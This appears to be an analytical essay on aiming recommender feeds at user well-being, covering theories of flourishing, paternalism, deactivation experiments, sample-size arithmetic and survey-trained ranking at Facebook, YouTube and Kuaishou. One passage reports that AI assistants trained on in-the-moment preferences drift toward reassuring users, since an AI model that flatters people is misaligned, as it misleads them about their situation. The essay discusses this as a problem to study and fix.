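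There are many other lists. Docherty and Biega cite a review that found 45 versions of eudaimonic well-being (roughly, living and functioning well rather than feeling good) and 63 measures of it. The OECD's Better Life Index, a framework for comparing countries, has eleven domains and combines self-reports with outside statistics such as life expectancy, air pollution and the homicide rate. Those statistics don't depend on anyone's mood, but a new ranking formula would barely affect something like the homicide rate, so they are of little use for comparing two feeds.

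### Weights, periods and other people

A questionnaire with several domains gives several scores, but a team choosing between two feeds usually wants a single score. The averages below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Relationships | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Meaning | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Total with equal weights | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| Total with 60% on emotion and 20% on each of the others | 6.90 | 6.76 |

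Feed B scores higher with equal weights, and feed A scores higher with the other weightings. If relationships and meaning split the remaining weight evenly, feed A scores higher once positive emotion gets more than about 44% of the total.

Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because they depend on how the domains are divided. A team that splits relationships into "friends" and "family" doubles the weight on relationships, perhaps without noticing. Dividing each score by its standard deviation stops a domain from dominating just because its scores vary more, but it also makes a typical difference in emotion count exactly as much as a typical difference in meaning. With a weighted average, a gain in one domain can make up for a loss in any other. Judging each feed by its lowest-scoring domain would prevent this, and would favour feed B by 6.2 to 6.0.

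The philosopher T.M. Scanlon thinks no theory is likely to explain how such different goods compare, because too much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counters that people make these comparisons all the time, for instance when they consider a well-paid job far from their friends. This is a fair reply, but it supports letting people set their own weights more than using one set for everybody.

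The team then has to combine scores across users as well as domains. If a change raises the scores of nine users in ten by 0.2 and lowers the tenth user's by 1.0, the average rises by 0.08. Stray warns that averages can miss harm to a particular city or subgroup, and that an effect can even reverse direction depending on how finely one divides the population (Simpson's paradox).

The period over which well-being is measured can also change the result. The Satisfaction with Life Scale gives people no time frame, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*, so each person decides how far back to look. Philosophers disagree about whether one can judge how well someone is doing at a moment or only over a whole life, and some think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total well-being. Engineers can't wait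 a lifetime for results, but a short test can mislead them. When YouTube stopped recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks but above its old level after three months. Stray and colleagues think systems need to optimise for well-being over months to years, and they list this as an open problem.

Flourishing is good for the person who flourishes, so a target that covers only the user's flourishing leaves out benefits to other people. In the example, the congratulations would please the friend, but the target would not count her friend's pleasure. It is clearer to give effects on others a separate term, and to say that the user's well-being depends partly on her friend's. Aristotle's description of a friend as "another self" might instead suggest that the friend's good is already part of the user's.

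*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) identifies groups other than users that a recommender system affects. For a music service, these include songwriters, performers, record labels and concert venue owners. For a system that recommends books to teachers, they include the children who end up with the books. Burke and colleagues suggest measures for each group, such as royalties for songwriters and ticket sales for venues. They list well-being as a goal for listeners, but the sample measures beside it are ratings, reviews, musical knowledge and sharing, none of which measures well-being. The example is only a sketch, but it illustrates how easily a convenient measure can replace the goal. They also point out that a platform can measure effects on these groups without using them in the ranking, so it can notice a harm before deciding how much weight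 to give it.

### Who chooses

Stray considers user control essential but insufficient. A manageable set of controls can't express a nuanced idea of a good life, and most people will leave the defaults alone, so somebody else still chooses for them. Choices that are good for each person can also be bad for society as a whole.

In practice, platforms have chosen the target themselves. Stray reconstructs from public statements how Facebook chose its target in 2017 and 2018. Its researchers cited studies suggesting that interacting with friends improves well-being and that passive scrolling can worsen it. The company then gave its product teams the goal of "meaningful social interactions", measured these with a survey of thousands of people, and trained a model to predict which posts would lead to them. Each step made the target easier to measure but moved it further from well-being. Stray found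 no record that Facebook had consulted the people it meant to benefit, and no public evaluation of how the change affected them.

Stray's process starts with identifying the community that the company wants to help. The company can choose all users, but then it can't manage the effects on one city or profession, and it leaves out non-users, such as residents of a quiet street that a navigation app fills with cars. The community then helps to select a metric, perhaps from an existing framework. Managers use the metric to judge the team that runs the system. This matters because a team responsible for well-being might drop the ranked feed altogether, which no adjustment to a ranking formula would achieve. Engineers either put the metric into the ranking formula or use it to evaluate other design changes. Finally, the company measures the effects on people and changes the metric if it is doing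 harm. The whole process stays open to outsiders.

Stray points to a standard for measuring the effects from the IEEE, an engineers' association. It compares changes among users with changes among non-users. If users' average life satisfaction went from 6.8 to 7.0 while non-users' went from 6.9 to 7.0, the estimated effect would be 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. People who avoid a platform may differ from those who use it, so a random holdout is better where the company can run one.

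The most concrete example of community involvement in Stray's paper is WeBuildAI, a project with a non-profit that matches donated food with volunteer drivers and local charities. Members of each group worked with researchers to build a model of the trade-offs they preferred, for example between a driver's travel time and the poverty of a neighbourhood. When a donation arrives, each model ranks the possible matches, and a voting rule combines the rankings. A platform could set domain weights the same way. Each participant's weights would produce a vote for feed A or feed B, so participants wouldn't have to agree on whether meaning matters more than pleasure. This would be much harder to do for a video site with billions of users than for a food charity.

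*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) argues for giving affected people more power than this. Designers usually come up with an idea, test it on old data, perhaps show it to a few users and then run an experiment. Users can therefore only react to something that already exists, through measures the designers picked. The paper describes a spectrum of alternatives. Consultation is the weakest, with designers informally asking people what they think. Involvement gives people a more substantial part in decisions, and participation lets them guide the process and even set its agenda. Co-production gives them an equal say over goals and outcomes. For example, listeners and musicians would help decide at the outset whether anyone needs a recommender, and would later have as much authority as the engineers to decide whether the test results justify a launch.

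Ekstrand and colleagues say that much of the work on this research agenda has yet to be done. They hypothesize that people will trust systems their communities helped to make. They also concede that evaluation metrics confuse even experienced designers and that no manageable workshop can represent a global population, so they suggest starting with small systems. That seems right for an artists' collective that wants to help patrons find its members' work. On a platform the size of YouTube, the nearest equivalent is probably to have a sample of users deliberate about the target, but those users would only be consulted unless the company bound itself to follow their decision.

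### A contested idea

Docherty and Biega doubt that there is a neutral concept of well-being for any of these procedures to measure. Defining well-being requires a view of how people ought to live and what kind of beings they are, and cultures differ on both. People have often used claims about human nature to defend oppression, as when opponents of women's suffrage called women naturally inferior in intellect. On their view, even a question about life satisfaction assumes that people are self-contained individuals who judge their own lives, whereas other traditions emphasise duty and social harmony. A platform that expands worldwide from a rich Western country takes that assumption with it.

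They also object that studying what feeds do to individuals draws attention away from low incomes, bad housing and discrimination, which shape people's lives before they open an app. They add that proper measurement would be intrusive. Docherty and Biega went through the eight questions of a test for internet addiction and asked which of them a platform could answer from engagement data. Only two symptoms, needing more and more time online and repeatedly failing to cut back, were likely to show up in that data. Most of the other questions concern life offline, such as lying to relatives or risking a job.

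Random assignment is a good answer to the complaint about social conditions. If a platform assigns users to two feeds at random, problems such as bad housing will be about equally common in both groups, and apart from chance, the difference in their average scores will come from the feeds. The platform doesn't have to explain why one user's life is going better than another's. It also has less need to pry, because it can compare the groups with a voluntary survey of a sample instead of inferring private details, such as the state of each user's marriage, from clicks.

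Cultural disagreement is harder to deal with. Stray reports that the single life-satisfaction question gives similarly reliable results across cultures, but that doesn't show it is the right question. Someone who thinks a good life consists in meeting one's obligations could reasonably reject the result. Probably the best a platform can do is give up on one universal score, publish the definition it uses, and let different communities choose different domains and weights. Docherty and Biega favour much of this. They add that participation can give users work they never asked for, and that designers should sometimes decide not to build a system at all.

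### Flourishing from within

Another objection is that nobody can flourish on someone else's behalf. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* takes its title from Mill, who wrote that human nature "is not a machine to be built after a model" but a tree that has to grow by its own inward forces. Aristotle held that people become virtuous by practice, and that they learn to judge what a situation requires only by living through many situations. If both are right, directing one's own life is part of flourishing. If a system made every choice correctly for someone, their life might be pleasant, but it would lack this part of flourishing. Better data wouldn't help, since people's past behaviour doesn't show who they are trying to become.

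The force of this objection depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist can ignore it, because a pleasure is just as pleasant when someone else arranged it, but anyone who counts character or autonomy as part of flourishing has to take it seriously. Even then, a recommender could aim at the conditions for flourishing, such as contact with friends, time for other things and knowledge of options a person hadn't considered. A teacher can't learn on a pupil's behalf either, yet some teachers are much better than others. The film in the example won't make the user more capable unless she gets the tools out, but recommending it gives her the chance to learn.

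The Cosmos Institute essay comes close to this position by the end. Its author would accept systems that show people the paths they didn't take, make leaving a realistic option and point out tensions between a user's commitments. The objection is therefore more a reason to change the target than to abandon it. It also implies that a feed could raise satisfaction and still fail, if its users became less inclined to choose for themselves. That would be hard to detect, because a user who accepts every recommendation may have stopped thinking or may be getting good recommendations.

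### Paternalism

Even if a recommender could help people flourish, it might be wrong for a company to train it to do so. People open a video app to watch videos, and a company that demotes gossip because gossip isn't knowledge is treating adults like children. One reply is that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone can think gossip worthless and also think that nobody may interfere with people who enjoy it. This reply works for a philosopher who only holds the theory, but not for a platform that ranks by it, because ranking by the theory is already acting on it.

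A stronger reply starts from Stray and colleagues' point that a ranked feed always needs an objective. A company that declines to choose flourishing usually keeps engagement as its objective, and optimizing for engagement also steers users.

This reply is correct about ranked feeds, but a company can decline to rank. A chronological feed of accounts the user follows favours whoever posts most often, but it involves no judgement about what is good for the user. Targets that steer people can also differ in how paternalistic they are. A shopkeeper who hides the sweets for customers' own good is claiming to know better than they do, unlike one who puts them by the till to make money, and some customers will resent that more even if they end up healthier. The reply does show that engagement isn't a neutral default. Both targets need a justification, and the objection that users never asked for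 this counts against both.

The charge of paternalism is much weaker if users consent. Platforms could get consent by letting people choose at sign-up between a recommender that serves their impulses and one that serves their considered wishes, as Anwar and colleagues suggest. The Cosmos Institute essay questions choices that are free only in form, arguing that few people stop to consider what they want when a "good enough" film is already on the screen. Defenders of nudges say that someone who is going to take the first film anyway might as well get a good one. The essay answers that the suggestion itself made it harder to deliberate. That may be true, but the objection applies at least as much to a feed built for engagement.

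The degree of interference also matters. Google and Bing add links to suicide prevention services when someone searches for suicide, which is a much milder step than removing results. For the user with an eating disorder, a platform could stop recommending dieting videos but still include them in search results.

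## How precisely well-being can be measured

A platform that wants to improve people's lives needs a measure sensitive enough to detect its feed's effects on them, which are probably small. The best guide to their size comes from experiments in which researchers paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram.

### Paying people to leave

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). They then paid a random group of those who wanted less than $102 (61%) to deactivate. This freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone.

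The group that left scored 0.09 SD higher than the control group on a well-being index. Life satisfaction improved most, by 0.12 SD, or 0.56 points on a scale where the control group averaged 12.26 out of 21. The researchers also asked about happiness in short daily text messages, and the effects on those answers were 0.01 to 0.06 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

A larger team, which included researchers at Meta, ran a similar experiment before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, compared people who left one of the platforms for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. At the end, 17,802 Facebook users and 13,480 Instagram users reported how much of the time over the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. Leaving Facebook improved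 the combined score by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result is less certain because its p-value rose from 0.016 to 0.14 when the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested, and so missed the threshold they had set in advance. The average effect on a single question was equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

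These figures compare using each app with whatever people did instead. Phone records from the 2020 experiment show that about three quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps, so the Instagram result is weak evidence about life offline. The figures also don't set an upper limit on how much a better ranking could help. The effects of a feed's good and bad posts may largely cancel out, and a ranking that kept only the good posts could help people more than quitting the app would.

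### Mood and the wording of questions

Answers about well-being depend partly on what is happening when people give them. In the 2020 experiment, the control groups reported a mood 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than at the start or in December. That difference was larger than the effect of removing Facebook. A company that surveyed its users in September, launched a new feed and surveyed them again in November might have blamed the feed for a drop in mood that coincided with the election.

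Random assignment solves this problem because both groups live through the same election, but only if they also answer at the same time. The people who left for six weeks tended to answer earlier than the control group, during the two weeks when news organisations were calling the result. Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the date of each response and found much the same effects.

Private causes of a bad mood, such as a poor night's sleep, average out across a large group but add noise. Psychologists call the share of variation in a score that reflects real differences between people its reliability, and noise shrinks a standardised effect according to

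measured effect = true effect × √reliability

The three mood questions had an estimated reliability of 0.79 in the Facebook sample, so a true effect of 0.068 SD would appear as 0.060. The reliability estimate is probably too high, because it is based on how well the three answers agree, and a poor night's sleep can lower all three together. If the reliability were actually 0.5, an observed effect of 0.060 would correspond to a true effect of 0.085 SD, and a study would need twice as many people to detect it as it would with a perfect measure.

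Answers also depend on how questions are worded and ordered. The mood questions were part of a long survey about politics, and someone who has just answered questions about the election may still have it in mind when asked how anxious they have felt. Allcott and colleagues accept that a different survey could have produced different effects. Platforms have the same problem with their own surveys. Participants in the workshop on ranking signals told Cunningham and colleagues that asking users whether a post angers them often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger people in general. They also said that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which leaves little room for an improvement to show. YouTube tried to solve this with a scale of mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

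### Who answers

For the Facebook part of the 2020 experiment, Meta invited 10.6 million users. Of these, 673,388 clicked on the invitation, 19,857 entered the main sample and 17,802 finished, or 0.17% of those invited. The researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups, but weighting can only correct for characteristics they had recorded. Someone who already suspects that Facebook makes them miserable may be more willing to accept money to leave it, and the researchers would have no record of that suspicion.

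A platform testing a new ranking doesn't have to persuade anyone to give up an app, so it should get a higher response rate. But the result can still be biased if one group responds more than the other. In the 2020 experiment, people who stayed off an app for six weeks were about two percentage points more likely than the other group to finish the last survey. If those extra people were a full standard deviation happier than the rest of their group, they alone would raise its average by about 0.02 SD, a third of the Facebook effect. Allcott and colleagues calculated that the Facebook effect would stay above zero even if the extra responses had distorted the result as much as possible.

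If a new feed ranking drove unhappy users away, the average well-being of the remaining users would rise. The company therefore has to survey everyone it originally assigned to that ranking, including people who no longer open the app.

### Getting used to things

People often adapt to changes in their lives, so a gain in reported well-being may fade. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason not to train AI systems for momentary boosts in mood.

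A fading score is hard to interpret. Suppose the friend's post from the earlier example revives a friendship, and the user's life satisfaction rises from 6 to 7 but is back at 6 a year later. She may no longer get any lift from the friendship, or she may enjoy it as much as ever but now compare her life with a higher ideal. In the second case, the improvement remains even though the score has fallen. A hedonist could ask about her mood to find out which is true, while an objective list theorist would ask whether she and her friend still talk.

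The effects measured by daily text message in the 2018 experiment showed no consistent trend over the four weeks, from which Allcott and colleagues infer that a longer break might not have had a different effect. This is weak evidence, because the effect in each week was indistinguishable from zero, so the experiment couldn't have detected it fading. A platform would need a holdout lasting many months to measure how an effect changes over time.

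### Whether the numbers even give an order

Two people who feel equally content may report different numbers, such as 7 and 8. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* uses the term "reporting function" for the rule each person follows to turn a feeling into a number. Answers are fully comparable only if each point on the scale marks an equal change in feeling and each number means the same thing to different people and at different times.

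Some people give higher scores than others who feel the same, and random assignment spreads these high and low raters evenly across both groups. It doesn't correct for a feed that changes how people use the scale. For example, a feed full of strangers' holidays might raise people's idea of what a 10 would be like, and their scores would fall even if they felt no worse.

Unequal steps are a deeper problem. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that if the answers tell us only the order of people's feelings, they usually can't tell us which of two groups is happier on average. An example from Bond and Lang's slides has two groups:

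| Group | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| B | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Group A has more very happy people than group B and no more unhappy ones, but its average happiness can still come out lower. The answers don't show how happy or unhappy people are within each category, so researchers have to make an assumption about the feelings behind them. They commonly assume that feelings in each group follow a bell curve. If people say "not too happy" when their feeling x is below 0 and "very happy" when it is above 1, the curve that fits group A has an average of −0.18 and a standard deviation of 1.40. The curve for group B has an average of −0.14 and a standard deviation of 1.10, so group B is happier on average. Group A's curve has to be wider to fit its additional very happy people, and because a bell curve is symmetric, this also makes some of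 A's unhappy people very unhappy, which lowers the group's average.

The data don't show that x is the right measure of happiness. We could equally use eˣ, which keeps everyone in the same order and predicts the same answers. On that measure, the averages are 2.23 for group A and 1.59 for group B, so A is again happier on average.

If happiness follows a bell curve in both groups, we can be sure which group has the higher average only if their variances are exactly the same. Other conditions would settle the order without any assumption about the curve, but when Bond and Lang tested them in nine prominent areas of happiness research, the data did not meet them. The argument applies directly to feeds, because a test of two ways of ranking a feed compares two group averages, and randomisation does not make the steps on the scale equal.

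One reply is that the scales don't have to be perfect. *A Happy Probability* is a direct response to Bond and Lang, and *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that we should ask how close the answers are to having equal steps, since a small departure makes no practical difference. We can work out how large a departure it would take to reverse a result. Suppose the group with the higher average has average m₁ and variance v₁, and the other group has m₂ and a larger variance v₂. Replacing x with e^(cx), where a larger c means a more strongly curved scale, reverses the order once

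c > 2(m₁ − m₂) / (v₂ − v₁)

In Bond and Lang's example, a c of just over 0.1 is enough to reverse the ranking because the two averages are so close. If a new feed raises average well-being by 0.09 SD, and the standard deviations are 1.00 with the new feed and 1.02 with the old one, reversing the result requires a c of about 4.5. On that scale, going from average to one standard deviation above it would be worth about 86 times as much as going from one standard deviation below average up to average. I doubt anybody uses a happiness scale like that. But if the standard deviations were 1.0 and 1.2, the higher step would need to be worth only about 1.5 times as much as the lower one, which isn't far-fetched.

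The objection matters most when a change makes some people much happier and others much unhappier, and little when it shifts everyone's well-being slightly in the same direction. A platform should therefore compare the spread of answers as well as the average.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, reply with behavioural data. They used about 700,000 observations, collected over four decades in three countries, to test whether people's ratings of their feelings predict later "get-me-out-of-here" actions, such as leaving a job, a partner or a neighbourhood. They chose these actions because leaving is a fairly unambiguous sign of unhappiness with a situation. They found that a single rating predicted behaviour better than a combined set of economic and social variables, and that the relationship was close to linear. People who rated their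 job satisfaction at 6 out of 7, for instance, had a 10% probability of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*.

If each step down the scale raises the chance of leaving a job, partner or neighbourhood by about the same amount, the simplest explanation is that the steps are about equal. The chance of leaving might instead rise unevenly with misery in a way that cancels out uneven steps, but it would be a strange coincidence for this to happen in all three cases. This evidence is good enough to reject the view that the numbers are meaningless. But it concerns large differences between people, such as between a 4 and a 6, whereas a new ranking formula might move the average by a few hundredths of a point.

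### How many people a comparison needs

Small effects are detectable if enough people answer. Suppose a platform randomly gives n people the old feed and n people the new one. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). To count as significant at the 5% level, the difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of experiments (80% power), the true effect d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting d = 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

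n = 15.7 / d²

| True effect | People needed in each group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 SD | 1,900 | Leaving Facebook in 2018 |
| 0.060 SD | 4,400 | Leaving Facebook in 2020 |
| 0.041 SD | 9,300 | Leaving Instagram in 2020 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | A hypothetical change to the ranking |

The formula assumes groups of equal size, a simple comparison of averages, and users who don't affect one another. The last assumption is doubtful on a social network, where a person's new feed can change what their friends see and post. If people also answer the same questions before the experiment, and those answers correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for them cuts the required number of users by about half, from 157,000 to 80,000.

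Knowing in advance who is likely to be affected also helps. Cunningham and colleagues note that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. If a ranking change improves well-being by 0.10 SD among one tenth of users and does nothing for the rest, the average effect is 0.01 SD and a test on everyone needs 157,000 people per group. A test on just the affected tenth needs 1,570 per group. A platform worried about dieting videos would do better to survey a few thousand people at risk of an eating disorder than a few hundred thousand ordinary users.

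The calculation also helps interpret the survey of 100,000 people in which Facebook found that its 2018 ranking change had made no difference to well-being. If half of them were in the holdout, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 SD. If only a tenth were, it had the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD. Either way, Facebook would almost certainly have noticed an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook, but it could easily have missed one of 0.01 SD. An effect of that size might still be well worth having across more than 2 billion users.

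### Why life satisfaction can't label a single post

Engineers would like to know which posts improve people's lives, so that they could train a model to find more of them. Someone who sees 100 items a day sees 3,000 in a month. If a month of the feed changes well-being by 0.09 SD in total, the average item changes it by

0.09 / 3,000 = 0.00003 SD

To detect an effect that small by showing one item to a random half of the participants, a platform would need about 17 billion people in each group.

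This average is right only if the items' effects add up and account for the whole effect of the feed. Some of the benefit of leaving Facebook probably came from the extra hour a day, in which case the items matter even less. Larger effects could also cancel out in the average. Suppose 1,455 of the 3,000 items each improve well-being by 0.001 SD and the other 1,545 each reduce it by the same amount. The total is still a loss of 0.09 SD, but each item's effect is more than thirty times as large as the average. Even so, testing one of them would take 15.7 million people per group. A few items may matter far more, such as a post that leads to a job or a video that sets off a relapse, but the platform can't tell in advance which ones.

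A company could skip the experiments and train a model on ordinary logs, using each user's monthly life-satisfaction score as the label for everything they saw that month. The labels would be very noisy, because work, health and family would account for almost all of their variation. The model would also be biased, however much data it had, because recommenders show different things to different kinds of people. If lonely users watch a lot of cat videos, the model would learn that cat videos go with low life satisfaction and might demote them, even if they were the best part of those users' day.

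Researchers call this a credit-assignment problem. A single result follows thousands of decisions, with nothing to show which of them made it better or worse.

A platform can still use life satisfaction to judge whole systems. When it randomly assigns people to two feeds, the thousands of tiny differences add up over each person's month, and the platform has to estimate only the difference between the two groups' averages. It can also test a category of items, such as celebrity gossip. If gossip makes up a tenth of the feed and has a typical effect, removing it changes well-being by about 0.009 SD, ignoring the effect of whatever replaces it, and the test needs about 194,000 people per group. But a platform that collected 10 million survey answers a year could make only about thirty comparisons a year that could detect a difference of 0.01 SD. That is enough to choose between a few designs,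 but far too few to tune the hundreds of terms in a large ranking formula.

### Ranking changes that barely register

Experience at the platforms is consistent with this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested alternative feeds on real users, found no detectable effect on well-being.

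Even satisfaction with the platform is hard to change. Facebook's 2018 change raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%, and an internal document from 2020 described measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Effects are easier to detect with narrower questions. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% while general well-being didn't change. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers but found it hard to increase their overall well-being.

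Ranking could still affect people's lives. Publishers pay attention to what the algorithm rewards, so changing it for all users could change what they write and film. An experiment on only some users can't measure this, because the treatment and control groups see posts by the same publishers.

### Comparing apps without an experiment

Surveys that compare users of different apps seem to offer a way around small effects, because the differences they find can be large. According to NDTV's *X, TikTok And Instagram Worse For Your Mental Health Than WhatsApp, Facebook*, the World Happiness Report 2026 found that people who used WhatsApp and Facebook more often were more satisfied with their lives, while people who used X, Instagram and TikTok more often were generally less happy and had more mental health problems. People who used social media for an hour a day or less were more satisfied than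 both heavier users and people who had internet access but didn't use social media.

The researchers attribute the difference between the apps to their purposes, since WhatsApp and Facebook connect people who know each other and the other three serve content that an algorithm selects. The data can't establish this explanation, though it may be right. People with many close friends have more reason to use WhatsApp, and would probably be happier than others even if they didn't use it. Unhappy people may turn to TikTok for distraction. The two groups of apps also overlap, because an algorithm ranks Facebook's Feed.

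The deactivation experiments show how far such comparisons can mislead. In the 2018 data, the correlation between Facebook use and well-being implied that leaving would improve well-being by 0.23 SD, but the experiment found an improvement of 0.09 SD. In the 2020 data, Allcott and colleagues tried the usual non-experimental methods for estimating effects. The errors went in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign. The experiments also don't support the report's contrast between Facebook and Instagram, because leaving Facebook improved people's mood at least as much as leaving Instagram did. The experiments and the report don't strictly contradict each other, since the experiments covered only Americans before elections and the report may reflect countries where people use Facebook differently. But where they differ, the experiments are better evidence of the apps'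 effects.

### Asking again later

Another approach is to ask people about an experience after they have had time to see how it turned out. Anderson and colleagues propose this for AI assistants that give personal advice. Companies train these assistants largely on which of two answers a person prefers at the time, and this favours reassurance. Someone who keeps asking about a partner's ambiguous messages may like being told each time that everything is probably fine, but regret it weeks later. Under their proposal, users who opt in would get follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would at first use the answers only to evaluate the system, and would train on them once research had validated them. Researchers would use questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale for whole studies, alongside questions about the particular decision.

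The order is sensible because errors do less harm in evaluation than in training. An error in an evaluation can mislead readers, but they can check it against other evidence. Training pushes the system towards whatever raises the score, even when the score is wrong.

Anderson and colleagues suggest turning a late answer into a training signal with a model that predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. Each step's credit is how much it changes the prediction. In a feed, if the model predicted an end-of-month satisfaction score of 6.80 before a session and 6.81 after it, the session's credit would be 0.01. This provides a signal after every session instead of once a month, but the model has to learn from the same noisy answers, and its errors would probably be much larger than 0.01.

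Anderson and colleagues acknowledge the objection that follow-ups are sparse, biased and a threat to privacy. They answer that companies should collect as little as possible, and that the present alternative is to train on measures such as engagement, whose long-run effects nobody audits. Making the surveys voluntary helps with privacy but worsens the bias, because people who opt in will differ from those who don't.

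Follow-ups are also easier for advice than for feeds. A person can remember one conversation about whether to leave a job and judge it a month later, but few people could say anything useful about the 3,000 items they scrolled past. A platform could instead ask users about one memorable item at a time, such as whether they are glad they watched a bicycle repair film last week. The answer covers much less than whether their life is going well, but it can be linked to a particular film.

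## Training on users' answers about single items

A user's answer about one film can serve as a training label for that film. *Optimizing the news feed* (Christiano, 2016) proposes building a whole feed on such labels. A site would ask people for considered judgements about what it had shown them, train a model to predict those judgements, and rank by the predictions instead of by engagement or advertising revenue.

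One reader, commenting on the post, doubted that any company would do this. Facebook was already surveying its users, but it also checked every change to the feed against engagement, time on the site and revenue, and the reader expected it to keep overriding users' preferences when following them would cost too much. Christiano replied that the cost to revenue would be small, that a better public image would help a company to hire, and that engineers sometimes improve things because they want to. He thought it more than 50% likely that within five years Google or Facebook would run a service that surveyed users in detail about what they wanted to see and explicitly optimised for their answers. He also expected such services to eventually maximise total welfare and take a share of it as payment. The reader objected that economists have many models in which markets settle on worse outcomes,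 with monopoly as the standard example.

Vendrov and Nixon later argued for much the same target in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, describing it as what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. A critic of their essay described several ways this could backfire. A model trained on too few judgements might give high scores to harmful posts unlike any in its training data. If the people who answered weren't typical, the feed might lose the mindless fun that everyone else wanted. And people might judge badly even on reflection, rejecting all "unvirtuous fun" and making the app so dull that nobody would use it.

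### What Facebook and YouTube built

Facebook had started on a weaker version ten months before Christiano's post. Zhang and Chen, in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, write that the company was asking tens of thousands of people a day to rate stories from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see them. People reported a better experience when the top stories were ones they would both rate highly and engage with. From February 2016, Facebook therefore ranked stories by combining its predictions of how likely a user was to want to see a story and how likely they were to like, comment on, click or share it.

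In 2019 Facebook began asking users "Is this post worth your time?", according to Gupta's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*. Facebook moves posts that people call worth their time up the feed and moves the others down. Gupta argues that the answers give a fuller picture than engagement because people mostly answer when they are not in the middle of reacting to a post. In 2021 the company began testing questions about whether a post was inspirational and whether people wanted more or less of a topic such as cooking or politics.

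YouTube also trains a neural network to predict viewers' survey responses and uses the predictions in ranking, as documented in a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The company has since said that it predicts responses for all viewers, including the great majority who never fill in a survey.

Christiano's forecast therefore only partly came true. Within five years both companies had surveys and models that predicted the answers, but neither ranked by the answers alone. Gupta writes that engagement will continue to be one of many types of signals. A company that ranks by both engagement and survey answers can give the answers less weight when the two conflict.

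A predicted answer can change what people see even when it is only one term among many. Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content for 15 days in 2020, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The result is encouraging because the question isn't about truth. People apparently consider much misinformation a waste of their time, even though it attracts engagement.

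Surveys also have an advantage over likes and user controls because the platform chooses whom to ask. A small group of very active users accounts for most likes. A page owner can urge followers to like a post but can't arrange for them to get the survey. Survey answers can also be more specific. Someone who likes a photo of a singer at the Grammys might care about the awards, the singer or the dress, and the platform can ask which.

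### "Good for the world" and "bad for the world"

Facebook also asked people whether posts were good or bad for the world. Participants in the workshop on ranking signals told Cunningham and colleagues that people often answer this question significantly differently from the question of whether they liked a post. For example, someone can enjoy a cruel joke about a politician and still think it is bad for the world.

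Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, drew more "bad for the world" answers than average and fewer "good for the world" answers. According to a 2020 press report, *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth*, Facebook's engineers ran a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", after the predicted probability of a "bad for the world" answer. When they demoted posts with a high probability, people opened Facebook less often.

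The fall in sessions could count against the change. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so fewer visits would mean that people got less from the feed. But that model leaves out habit, and someone may open Facebook mainly to follow an argument from the day before. The survey question also had little to do with the user's own benefit. If people enjoy some posts that they consider bad for everyone else, a feed with fewer of them could be worse for its users and better for the world. We can't tell from sessions whether the benefit to the world would justify the loss to users, but the fall does explain why a company that treats visits as a main goal would be reluctant to demote these posts strongly.

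The choice of question was partly strategic. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Several platforms at the workshop had experimented with wording to find questions that matched quality measures they already used, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial intervention. Checking a question against other evidence is fine, but a company that tries twenty wordings and keeps the one that agrees with its existing policy can't then present the answers as independent support for that policy.

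### Kuaishou's question

The most detailed public account of a system trained on survey answers is *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). It describes EASQ, a system from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. While a video plays, a small panel at the bottom of the screen shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users answer with one tap, choosing satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The uncertain option is there so that people without a clear view don't have to guess.

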